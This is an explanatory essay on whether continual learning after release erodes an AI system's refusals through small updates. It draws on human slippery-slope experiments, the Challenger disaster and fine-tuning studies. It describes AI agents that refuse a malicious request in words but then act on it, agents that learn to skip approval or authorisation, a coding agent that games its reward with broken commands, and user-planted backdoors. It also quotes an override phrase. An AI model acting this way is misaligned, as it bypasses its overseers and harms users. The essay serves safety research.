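# Can continual learning erode an AI system's safety commitments through small steps?

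## What it means for a learning system to lose a safety commitment

Continual learning is any process by which an AI system's behaviour keeps changing in response to experience after release. Developers do most of their safety testing before release, on a fixed version of the system, and the results hold only for that version. If the system keeps learning, its behaviour can move away from those results, and it may come to accept harmful requests it used to refuse.

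The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, follows an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, through six months of use. Before release, evaluators ask CodeBot to write malware, and it refuses and explains why. After release it keeps learning from its users, some of whom object when it refuses. They say they are security professionals who need the code for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Many of them are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever leaves users satisfied, CodeBot learns that people who object usually have a good reason, and over thousands of conversations its threshold for refusing rises. By the sixth month it may grant the request it refused at release. Nobody attacked it, and no single update looked wrong, because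 each made it only slightly more willing to help people who mostly had legitimate reasons for asking.

### Weights, refusals and forgetting

A large language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little until the output is useful. Developers first train the model on a large body of text and then adjust the weights further so that it behaves acceptably, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Researchers measure the result by sending the model a fixed set of such requests and calculating the share it declines, called its refusal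 rate. For example, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) uses requests from a public collection called HarmBench and scores plain refusal separately from resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can change every weight, or it can leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. The usual method for training an adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a matrix of weights W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The news site Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, compares an adapter to a sticky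 note in a cookbook. The printed recipe remains underneath, but the cook follows the note while it is there. Similarly, a LoRA adapter can change what a model refuses without changing any of the original weights, and a developer can later remove it.

Training on new material also tends to overwrite what a network learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This can affect safety because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nothing separates the weights that carry safety training from those that carry skills. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem still is. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers it less of a problem than before, because large models have more capacity and because developers can train adapters or mix old training data in with the new. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models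 forget more. How well refusals survive seems to depend a good deal on how the developer taught them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gave models safety training and then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless instructions. Models that had learned a stock refusal lost it quickly. Refusals held up best in models whose safety training included an analysis of why each request was harmful.

### Three levels of continual learning

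A system can store what it learns outside its weights as well as in them. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, argues that evaluators should follow a system's behaviour over time instead of testing it once. It distinguishes three levels of change according to where the change is stored.

In-context learning lasts for one session. For example, a chatbot told to keep its answers short does so until the conversation ends. An agent can also start behaving less safely within a session. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refused a malicious request in words but began inspecting files or changing the system a few steps later.

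In memory-based learning, the weights stay the same and the system saves what it learns in an external store, such as notes, procedures or documents that it looks up in later sessions. An agent that handles refunds might note that small refunds went through without approval, and skip approval the following week. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that revise themselves in this way, found stored updates in which urgency, or the habit of reusing a workflow, had become permission to skip confirmation or authorisation.

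Weight-based learning changes the model's own parameters, as CodeBot's updates do. It is the hardest of the three to undo selectively. An operator can delete a bad note, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. Restoring an earlier copy works, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

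Some writers, including the Oxford group, use "continual learning" only for changes to weights. The wider usage suits questions of safety better, because a line in a memory file can remove a refusal as effectively as a change of parameters. That usage still needs a limit. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a memory store may fill up without the agent learning anything, and counts as learning only a lasting change in later behaviour caused by experience. The boundaries between the levels are also not sharp. Song (2026), in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, surveys methods that store memories as adapters or other parameters and add them to the model as it runs. Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, proposes a model that keeps regenerating part of its weights from the ongoing conversation. Both belong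 with weight-based learning, because they leave no readable note for an overseer to inspect.

In-context and memory-based learning are widely used, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changing weights after release as still under research. Later accounts from 2026 mostly agree. In August, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* treated daily updates to a base model as a future development. In September, the newsletter Gradient Flow published *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, which counted more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. It judged, however, that stored memories and revised instructions were arriving first and that routine weight updates were the harder step. On 27 October, Google Research still wrote in *The sleep framework* that language models "remain largely static" once deployed.

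The coding tool Cursor is a large exception. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted therefore earns p − 0.25 on average, so training pushes the model to show suggestions when p exceeds 0.25. Each round of releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, extends the approach to Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interaction into reward signals, adjusts all the weights,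 tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse, as often as every five hours. Both descriptions of the update cycle predate Cursor's change of name to Grok Build, which Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

So a major product has updated its weights from live use. In the process, Composer picked up habits its developers had not chosen. It began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The team corrected both habits. Neither concerned safety, and neither post reports a refusal rate, so Cursor is evidence that the mechanism in the CodeBot story exists, but not that it erodes refusals.

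### What counts as a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a stable disposition to refuse, stop or report a specified kind of harm, measured by behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly defines a model's disposition by what the model does when it faces a dangerous request, a correction or a chance to gain more access. This definition leaves open whether the system has values or understands why the harm is wrong. A verbal refusal is not enough, so the agents that declined a malicious request and then started on it had no commitment in this sense.

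An agent can tolerate a harm in four ways. Take the theft of customers' passwords:

- doing it: the agent copies the passwords itself in the course of a task;
- helping with it: the agent writes the script for a user who asks;
- approving it in others: the agent reviews another program's code, sees that it collects passwords, and passes it;
- failing to report it: the agent comes across the theft while working on something else and leaves it out of its summary.

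An ordinary refusal rate mainly measures whether an assistant helps with harmful requests. If the assistant kept refusing to write a harmful script but became less careful in its code reviews, the rate would not change. Averaging across all behaviours can also hide changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a change, concentrated in a few dimensions of behaviour, that a single overall score would have missed.

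### Three claims about small steps

The worry about small steps combines three claims that need different evidence. Cumulative erosion means that the safety losses from successive updates add up, whatever their order. A path effect means that the same experiences, in the same amounts, lead to different final behaviour when their order changes. Unnoticed erosion means that an overseer misses a loss because each step is small, so unlike the other two, it depends as much on the overseer as on the system.

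Suppose an overseer sends an assistant the same 100 harmful requests at release and after every update. The assistant refuses 96 at release, which is the release baseline. The overseer compares each checkpoint (a frozen copy of the system at one moment of its learning) with the previous one, and investigates if the number of refusals falls by five or more. The assistant then goes through eight updates, with material that ranges from mild to severe.

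| Case | Refusals out of 100 | Cumulative erosion | Path effect | Unnoticed erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady large losses | Each update costs 6, in any order; ends at 48 | Yes | No | No |
| Loss that depends on order | From mild to severe: 96 until the last update, then 60. Shuffled: 96 throughout | No | Yes | No |
| One small loss | One update costs 4 and the rest nothing, in any order; ends at 92 | No | No | Yes |
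| Steady small losses | Each update costs 4, in any order; ends at 64 | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, the CodeBot case, a third of the refusals disappear and the overseer's rule never triggers an investigation. If the overseer had compared each checkpoint with the release baseline, the second update, at eight below, would have triggered one. The choice of comparison matters more as updates become more frequent. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's tests as a guard against a version worse than the previous one. A new version every five hours would mean about 870 versions in six months. If each version refused, on average, one fewer of every 2,000 harmful requests, the refusal rate would fall by more than 40 percentage points over that period. This calculation is hypothetical, and nobody has measured such a loss in Composer.

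*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar combination in federated learning, in which many devices train their own copies of a model and a server merges the results. Each round starts from the previous merged model, so small losses may compound, and merging can hide them. The paper models how this could happen, which is weaker evidence than observing it.

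A researcher could test for cumulative erosion by applying the same updates in several random orders. The results would support it if the refusal rate ended about equally far below the baseline each time, and if the total drop was close to the sum of the drops each update causes on its own. A falling refusal rate over a single sequence of updates is consistent with cumulative erosion, but it doesn't rule out that the order of the updates caused the drop.

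Detecting a path effect requires comparing groups. A gradual arm sees a series of increasingly serious steps that ends in a serious harm, and an abrupt arm sees the same final harm without the earlier steps. Psychologists have run comparisons of this kind on people. If the gradual arm ends up more tolerant, the small steps may be the cause, but so may the amount of wrongdoing, since the gradual arm has seen more of it. A shuffled arm, which sees the gradual arm's material in random order, helps separate these explanations. Only a difference between the gradual and shuffled arms is a path effect.

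Evidence that erosion goes unnoticed has to come from overseers. Researchers would show them records in which the same overall loss of a safety commitment happens either in one step or in many, and count how often they raise an alarm. An overseer who never looked at refusals would miss both versions, which would show neglect rather than an effect of small steps.

### Drift, correction and attack

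Refusing less is sometimes an improvement. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, as when an assistant will not explain how to kill a frozen process because of the word "kill". Training this away reduces refusals, as it should. Safety drift is a change in a safety commitment, relative to the released system, that nobody decided on. (*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* uses the term more narrowly, for the gap between refusing and acting within one session.) To tell correction from drift, an overseer needs separate refusal counts for harmless and harmful requests, and a record of what the developer meant to change. If the developer set out to fix over-refusal and the assistant now also writes malware, the malware is drift because nobody decided to allow it.

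CodeBot's penetration testers are a harder case because some of them should get the help they ask for. A company could reasonably decide to help testers who prove that they have the system owner's permission. That change would be justified, and its stated scope could be checked. CodeBot's updates instead make it willing to help anyone who objects, which nobody at the company chose. A developer may also knowingly weaken a commitment that should have stayed, but the fault then lies in the decision, and no drift test will detect it.

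In a deliberate attack, someone intends the change but has no right to make it. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* raises the possibility that users of a model that pools what it learns from everyone could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off. Pacchiardi and colleagues also distinguish divergence caused by harmless use from divergence caused by manipulation. The resulting behaviour may be the same in both cases, and so may the words that caused it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative remarks that many people who type "ignore previous instructions" are annoyed developers trying to get their work done. An overseer who finds CodeBot writing malware therefore has to trace which conversations it learned from and who was behind them. Blocking a few accounts may stop an attacker, but it would not stop divergence caused by updates that reward satisfying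 thousands of honest users.

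## What experiments on people say about gradual and abrupt wrongdoing

Psychologists have tested the idea of a slippery slope in two ways. Some ask people to judge another person's conduct as it gets worse, and others give people a chance to cheat and watch what they do. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, ran the best-known experiments on judging others. Their example was an auditor who has approved three years of honest statements from a client. The auditor would probably object if the client broke the law in the fourth year, but might sign if the client had instead stretched the rules a little further each year. Gino and Bazerman expected this partly because people judge each case against the last one they accepted, and partly because people may not notice a slow change at all. Their participants judged someone else's conduct, as an overseer does, so the experiments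 are relevant to unnoticed erosion.

### The jar of pennies

Each participant, acting as "approver", looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each shown with an estimate of how much money the jar contained. The participant accepted or rejected each estimate. To accept one, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

The jar always held about $10. In the abrupt arm, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in round 11. In the gradual arm, they rose by 40 cents a round, starting in round 2, and reached $13.59 by round 10. From round 11 to round 16, people in both arms saw the same estimates of about $14, and the experiment compared how often each group approved them.

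An approver earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for one they rejected. The computer checked one estimate in ten at random, and the approver lost $5 if they had accepted it and it was more than 10% off. Accepting a $14 estimate that was more than 10% off therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, an average gain of 6 cents. Below $12.50, accepting such an estimate lost money on average. Participants got no feedback until the end, so going unpunished for earlier approvals cannot have made people in the gradual arm bolder.

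There is some support for treating the approval of a bad guess about pennies as wrongdoing. Participants had earlier made estimates themselves and were paid 8% of any figure an approver accepted, so they knew that estimators had a motive to exaggerate. Gino and Bazerman also asked 36 other people to rate the estimates, and the more inaccurate these people thought an estimate was, the less ethical they considered it (a correlation of 0.43). However, an honest estimator can also guess too high.

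The gradual arm approved more of the inflated estimates in all four studies:

| Study | People | What approvers earned | Approval, gradual arm | Approval, abrupt arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of accepted estimates, with a possible $5 penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | As in Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
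| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

With 38 people in each arm of Study 1, the 28-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 42 points. Even taken at face value, the study left the size of the effect very uncertain.

Study 2 tested whether people in the gradual arm believed the figures they were approving. After round 12, participants stopped approving estimates and made their own, with payment for accuracy. The average guess was $11.14 in the gradual arm and $10.23 in the abrupt arm. So the rising figures had made people think the jar held more, but not by enough to explain most of the approvals. Only someone who thought the jar held at least $12.73 could honestly have approved an estimate of $14. If the gradual arm's guesses in round 13 followed a bell curve, about one person in five thought it held that much, yet 59% had approved such an estimate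 in round 12.

The statistics for Study 2 also misstate the number of judgements. The test comparing 43% with 12% is reported as using 200, but 74 people judged two estimates each, which makes 148. The published test value of 24.1 matches 43 and 12 approvals out of 100 each. The correct value is about 17.9, which would still be very unlikely to arise by chance if the judgements were independent.

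In Study 3, half the participants received a fixed fee, so they gained nothing by approving. Approval fell in both arms, but the gap between the arms remained. People in the gradual arm also decided faster (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and, when asked to complete word fragments such as "CH___", produced fewer words like "cheat". Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that people in the gradual arm had not thought about the ethical side of the decision. It could equally mean that they found the estimates more believable.

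Study 4 reversed the incentive by paying approvers $1 for each correct judgement. Approving an inflated estimate now meant missing that payment, but people in the gradual arm still did it more often. This is the most relevant of the four results for an overseer because these approvers wanted to catch the exaggeration and failed.

### Whether the result still stands

Bazerman, one of the paper's two authors, no longer stands by its claims. In a statement dated 25 February 2025, he writes that he has "lost faith in the paper's claims" and reports that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication, which by definition followed the original method closely, did not confirm the original result. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Gino record who collected the data and who had access to it. According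 to his entries there, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had access to the raw data.

Bazerman's statement doesn't name the study or give the replication's sample size or approval rates, so it's unclear whether the effect disappeared, shrank or reversed. A single failed replication doesn't prove that an effect is absent, but the original data aren't available, so other researchers can't check how the first result came about. The percentages in the table therefore show only what the paper reported, and shouldn't be used to predict how people, let alone AI systems, will behave.

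Harvard has found Gino responsible for research misconduct in four papers, but the 2009 paper is not one of them. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), the three psychologists who write the blog Data Colada, presented what they described as evidence of fraud in four papers she had co-authored. *Harvard Business School's Damning Unsealed Report On Francesca Gino* (Byrne, 2024) describes the university's own investigation. A three-person committee examined five allegations about papers published in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. It concluded on all five, by a preponderance of the evidence, that she had committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", although one member dissented on an allegation about the 2012 paper. The committee also recommended an audit of her other studies.

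Gino denies the allegations. Harvard, which she was already suing, revoked her tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her remaining claims. He held that no reasonable jury could find that Harvard had revoked her tenure dishonestly or without a reasonable basis (Flaherty, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*, 2026). But he did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, 2026). She has asked him to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim against her is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, 2026).

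*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* is easy to confuse with Bazerman's failed replication, but it failed to replicate another paper. It tested whether people judge a decision as less ethical when it happens to turn out badly, which is unrelated to gradual change.

### Small steps or more exposure?

The jar experiment has another problem, which a successful replication would not have solved. Before round 11, the gradual arm had already seen inflated estimates and the abrupt arm had seen none. The inflation in the gradual arm was 0 in round 1, 40 cents in round 2, 80 cents in round 3 and so on up to $3.60 in round 10. The total is

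0.40 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 0.40 × 45 = $18.

In seven of those ten rounds, the estimate was more than 10% too high. So by the time people in both arms judged the same $14 estimates, those in the gradual arm had already judged many false figures. Their higher approval rate could have come from the small steps or from having seen so much exaggeration.

Participants in the abrupt arm also saw a jar of about $10 with a correct estimate ten times in a row. They had a good idea of what $10 in pennies looked like when the $14 estimate arrived, whereas participants in the gradual arm had been learning the wrong answer since round 2. An overseer who has recently seen normal cases may well catch more, but that could be due to this training rather than the size of the jump.

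The results of Study 1 suggest that exposure has some effect of its own. In the abrupt arm, approval was 3% in round 11, 24% in round 12 and 37% in round 16, although the estimates stayed at about $14 throughout. Gino and Bazerman suggest that these participants may have adapted to the exaggeration or started to doubt their own judgement. Either would be an effect of repetition without any gradual increase. The jump between rounds 11 and 12 needs a different explanation, since approval also jumped in the gradual arm, from 26% to 61%, where the only change at that point was that the estimates stopped rising. Perhaps the jar in the round 11 photograph looked emptier.

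The jar experiment had no comparison group that went through the same steps in shuffled order. Even if its data were beyond doubt, it could not have shown that the order of the steps had an effect separate from exposure to them.

### When people do the cheating themselves

Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian (2015) ran four experiments on people's own cheating, rather than their failure to object to someone else's exaggeration. Participants worked on problems over several rounds and could earn money by cheating. In the gradual condition, the opportunity started small and grew. A hidden code let the researchers match each participant's discarded worksheet with the answers they had handed in. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people in the gradual condition cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions.

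Welsh and colleagues explain this by moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for what they do. Someone might decide that the harm is trivial, that everyone does it, or that someone else is responsible. A small act is easy to excuse, and a person who has accepted the excuse can use it again for a slightly bigger act. Salespeople use a similar technique when they ask for a small favour before a large one, and researchers have also tried this on language models. Welsh and colleagues found that people slid into wrongdoing less when the experimenters first put them in a cautious frame of mind, focused on avoiding mistakes. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that cautious people cheat less under any conditions.

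*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro, Ariely and Sharot, 2016) examined how lies grow when the stakes stay the same. Its 80 participants saw jars of pennies and advised a partner, who had a poorer view, on how much money was inside. The researchers varied who gained if the advice was wrong. When participants themselves gained, their exaggerations grew over successive rounds. When only the partner gained, at the participant's expense, people still exaggerated but by a steady amount. Twenty-five participants did the task in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to lying over time, and the more its response fell after one lie, the more the next lie tended to grow. Garrett and colleagues concluded that people get used to their own dishonesty, but the evidence for that mechanism is a correlation. The study indicates that self-serving lies can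 build up. It did not test a large, sudden temptation, so it can't show whether small steps lead to worse lies than one large temptation would.

In *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) reported six experiments in which repeated transgressions could turn into continuous dishonesty. Gradual change, self-serving rewards and unfair financial treatment made this transition more likely. Drawing people's attention to their own self-interest made it less likely. These findings broadly support Welsh's and Garrett's, though the experiments did not repeat either earlier design and Ariely was one of Garrett's co-authors.

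Some of the evidence for escalation is only evidence for repetition. In one of the studies in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, participants could send a deceptive message to another player in each of two rounds. Of those who deceived in round 1, 68% sent the same message in round 2. The paper counts this as escalation because it is a further unethical act, but the lie was no bigger. Everyone who was honest in round 1 stayed honest, so the pattern could reflect differences between people rather than an effect of the first lie. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, which studies whether satisfaction with pay can make the slippery slope disappear, likewise defines the slope as repeating and escalating. Repetition and escalation have different consequences for AI oversight. If an AI agent skips the same approval every week, an overseer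 has a fixed problem to find, but an agent that skips more important approvals each week becomes more dangerous the longer the overseer takes to find the problem.

### When one large temptation does more

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. In their game, participants competed for a public contract and could bribe the official who awarded it. Some could offer a severe bribe straight away, while others reached that option only after minor forms of corruption. In four experiments, severe bribery was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly. The size of the payoffs was held constant, so neither higher profit nor people's evaluations of the acts explained the difference.

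One possible reason is that a person who takes one big bribe has to justify only one act, and may tell themselves that it was a unique opportunity. Someone who takes the gradual route has to justify each step, and can change their mind at every stage.

The gradual route also looks safer because people drop out along the way. Suppose 80% of people would accept a severe bribe offered directly. If they must first agree to two minor acts, and 80% of those asked agree each time, only 64% reach the severe bribe. Even if all of them took it, the gradual route would lead fewer people to severe corruption than the abrupt one. Counting only the people who reach the last decision would bias the comparison the other way, because they have already shown that they are willing to be corrupt, while the abrupt group includes everyone. How a study counts people who drop out can therefore determine which route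 appears worse.

### Can both results be right?

The two findings could both be right, because the tasks differ. In the jar experiment, the wrongdoing was hard to see because an approver had to judge from a photograph whether a figure was too high, and a series of rising figures made that harder. In the bribery game, participants knew when they were paying a bribe, so taking small steps could do little to hide the wrongdoing from them.

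The experiments also differed in when participants could gain from cheating. In Welsh's experiments, each round had a separate reward, and someone who had cheated early for a small sum had practice and an excuse when the sum grew. Garrett's participants could gain from every lie. Köbis's participants could get the large advantage in one move, which may have made the minor acts feel like unnecessary wrongdoing. Together, these results suggest that small steps do more damage when each is hard to recognise as wrong or easy to excuse, and less when each is obviously wrong and gives people another chance to refuse.

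This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. Testing it would mean changing one feature at a time, for instance by running the bribery game with early favours that might pass for ordinary hospitality. There may also be less to explain. If the jar effect isn't real, the remaining conflict is between results on different kinds of cheating, and we don't need to explain why judging others works differently.

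### Normalization of deviance

Outside the laboratory, the usual evidence for gradual decline comes from studies of accidents. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is a history of the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. The book introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal.

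The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber rings sealed the joints between them. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged these rings. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. As more flights came back with damaged rings, they accepted a wider range of damage. In Vaughan's account, these engineers followed the official procedures and didn't knowingly break rules, and every safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. Challenger then launched in unusually cold weather, which made the rubber less able to seal the joint.

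The approvers in the jar experiment received no feedback, so any change in them came from the estimates alone. NASA's engineers did get feedback after each flight, but it was misleading, because a flight can return safely with a dangerous fault. The refund agent described earlier, which stops asking for approval after noting that small refunds went through without it, is more like NASA's engineers than the approvers, because it also takes the absence of trouble as permission.

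Case studies like Vaughan's can follow real experts over several years, with lives at stake, and show how meetings and paperwork turned an anomaly into routine, which laboratory games don't do. But Vaughan chose Challenger because it ended in disaster. Many organisations presumably relax a standard bit by bit without an accident, sometimes because the standard was too strict, and few people write books about them. A historian also can't rerun events to find out what caused them. NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, and that pressure might have led to the same decision without the earlier flights. Testing the effect of gradualness would require an abrupt arm, in which the same managers decided whether to launch after serious ring damage had appeared for the first time the month before, and no such case exists.

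### What carries over to AI systems

The effect sizes don't carry over to language models. One of the researchers who reported the jar percentages no longer supports them, and the other experiments measured people who feel guilt, make excuses and get used to their own lies. A language model may or may not behave similarly after learning from text written by such people. An update to its weights could lower its refusal rate without anything resembling an excuse.

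The comparison between gradual and abrupt exposure is more useful. Researchers can expose one copy of an AI system to harmful material gradually and another abruptly, then give both the same final test. They should also match the amount of harmful material, which Gino and Bazerman did not do. The statistical test should allow for a difference in either direction, because Köbis and colleagues found more severe wrongdoing after the abrupt offer. It would also help to test how an agent reviews other programs' work separately from how it acts itself.

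## How repeated weight updates weaken refusals

Training a language model on harmless material can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, after fine-tuning chat models on ordinary instructions. In the same year, Yang and colleagues undid a model's safety training with about 100 deliberately harmful examples, and Lermen and colleagues showed that training only a LoRA adapter could also undo safety training.

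Later experiments confirmed the basic finding and showed that some harmless tasks do far more damage than others. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's open model Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned separate copies on different harmless tasks. The copy trained on maths problems fulfilled 66.0% of harmful test requests, the copy trained on Python programming 46.4%, and the copy trained to label film reviews as positive or negative only 6.2%. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the film-review examples with harmful ones, that last figure rose to 78.3%.

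### Why harmless training can do this

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from those in the training examples. The training program calculates the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. It then moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, changing them by −η × g_task, where g_task is the gradient for the new task and η is the step size.

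The same weights also produce the model's refusals. Suppose we measure a second loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and call its gradient g_safety. For a small step, training on the new task changes this safety loss by approximately

−η × (g_task · g_safety),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, the gradients conflict and the safety loss rises. For example, take a model with two weights, g_task = (3, 1), g_safety = (−2, 1) and η = 0.01. The sum is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so the step raises the safety loss by about 0.05 while it lowers the task loss by about 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning never calculates the safety loss, so nothing corrects the rise. Alssum and colleagues therefore treat lost refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task and the user's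 data as the new one.

Losses could add up in this way, but that is no reason to think that small steps are worse than one large step. If the gradients stayed the same, ten steps of 0.001 would raise the safety loss by as much as one step of 0.01, and the order of the updates would make no difference. In a real model the gradients change as the weights move, so order can matter. We can't tell from the formula whether a gradual route would then do more harm or less.

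Safety training also seems to be shallow. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises later work by Qi and colleagues, which found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A reply that opens with "I can't help" will therefore probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with the first step of a recipe will probably continue as a recipe. Training on thousands of harmless examples in which the question is answered straight away could make the model more likely to open with an answer, whatever the question.

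Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models also tend to revert to what they learned before safety training. In their theory, larger datasets influence a model more strongly, and pretraining uses far more text than safety training. Further training can then move the model back toward its earlier behavior.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for signs of this. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 harmless instructions, varying only how they picked the examples. The original Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, fulfilled 2.1% of harmful requests. This rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection, and 5.8% after training on examples with moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples also left the model's predictions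 closest to those of the pretrained model, as Ji's theory would suggest. But the researchers found only a modest tendency for these gradients to point back towards the pretrained weights in the last layer of the network, and none in the middle layers.

According to Bach and colleagues, the damaging examples tend to come from short-answer tasks, where the model's tendency to write long replies conflicts with the short answers it is trained to copy. The film-review result seems to conflict with this explanation, because that task's answers are single labels and it did the least damage of the three. The two teams used different models and data, which may account for the discrepancy, but nobody can yet reliably predict how many refusals a model will lose from training on a given harmless dataset.

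A large change inside a model can accompany either a loss of refusals or a gain, so the size of the change doesn't show whether refusals have weakened. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open models depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tracked this direction in Mistral-7B during harmless training. It turned well away from its starting point (a similarity of 0.74, where 1 means no change). It turned about as far (0.72) when they mixed in examples of correct refusals, yet that model fulfilled only 1% of harmful requests.

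### Several updates in a row

To test what happens when a company adapts the same model repeatedly, Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then programming, using 5,000 examples for each subject. They ran the sequence five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. Without protection, Llama's average safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first subject, 61.5 after the second and 43.6 after the third. Mistral's fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the whole sequence. When the team added finance and then science, Llama's score fell to 32.7 and then 24.9.

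The score is supposed to be an average of three measurements:

safety score = (refusal rate + truthfulness + (100 − bias)) / 3.

The refusal rate comes from 200 HarmBench requests, and the truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Their average can't show which one fell, because it would also drop if a model kept all its refusals but became less truthful.

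The published numbers are also difficult to reconcile with the formula. For an average of 91.4, the three parts must add up to 274.2. Even if Llama refused every harmful request and showed no bias, it would need 74.2 on TruthfulQA. The newer models that Bach and colleagues fine-tuned scored between about 38 and 50 on that test, although the comparison is rough because TruthfulQA has more than one scoring method. Llama's fall of 47.8 points is also hard to explain, because a model that went from refusing everything to refusing nothing would lose only 33.3 points from that change. Truthfulness and bias would have had to become much worse as well, and it isn't obvious why training on medicine, law and code would do that.

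Mistral's average starting score of 88.7 is even harder to believe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 fulfilled 52.1% of HarmBench requests before any fine-tuning. If it refused the other 47.9%, its average would be only 82.6 even with perfect scores for truthfulness and bias. The two teams may have used different versions of Mistral or judged the replies differently, but those differences would have to explain a large gap.

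Guo and colleagues use 91.4 as Llama's starting refusal rate in an appendix, so the scores may really be refusal rates. That would make Llama's scores easier to believe, but Mistral's starting score even less plausible. The paper is reasonable evidence that safety fell over the sequence, but poor evidence of how far it fell.

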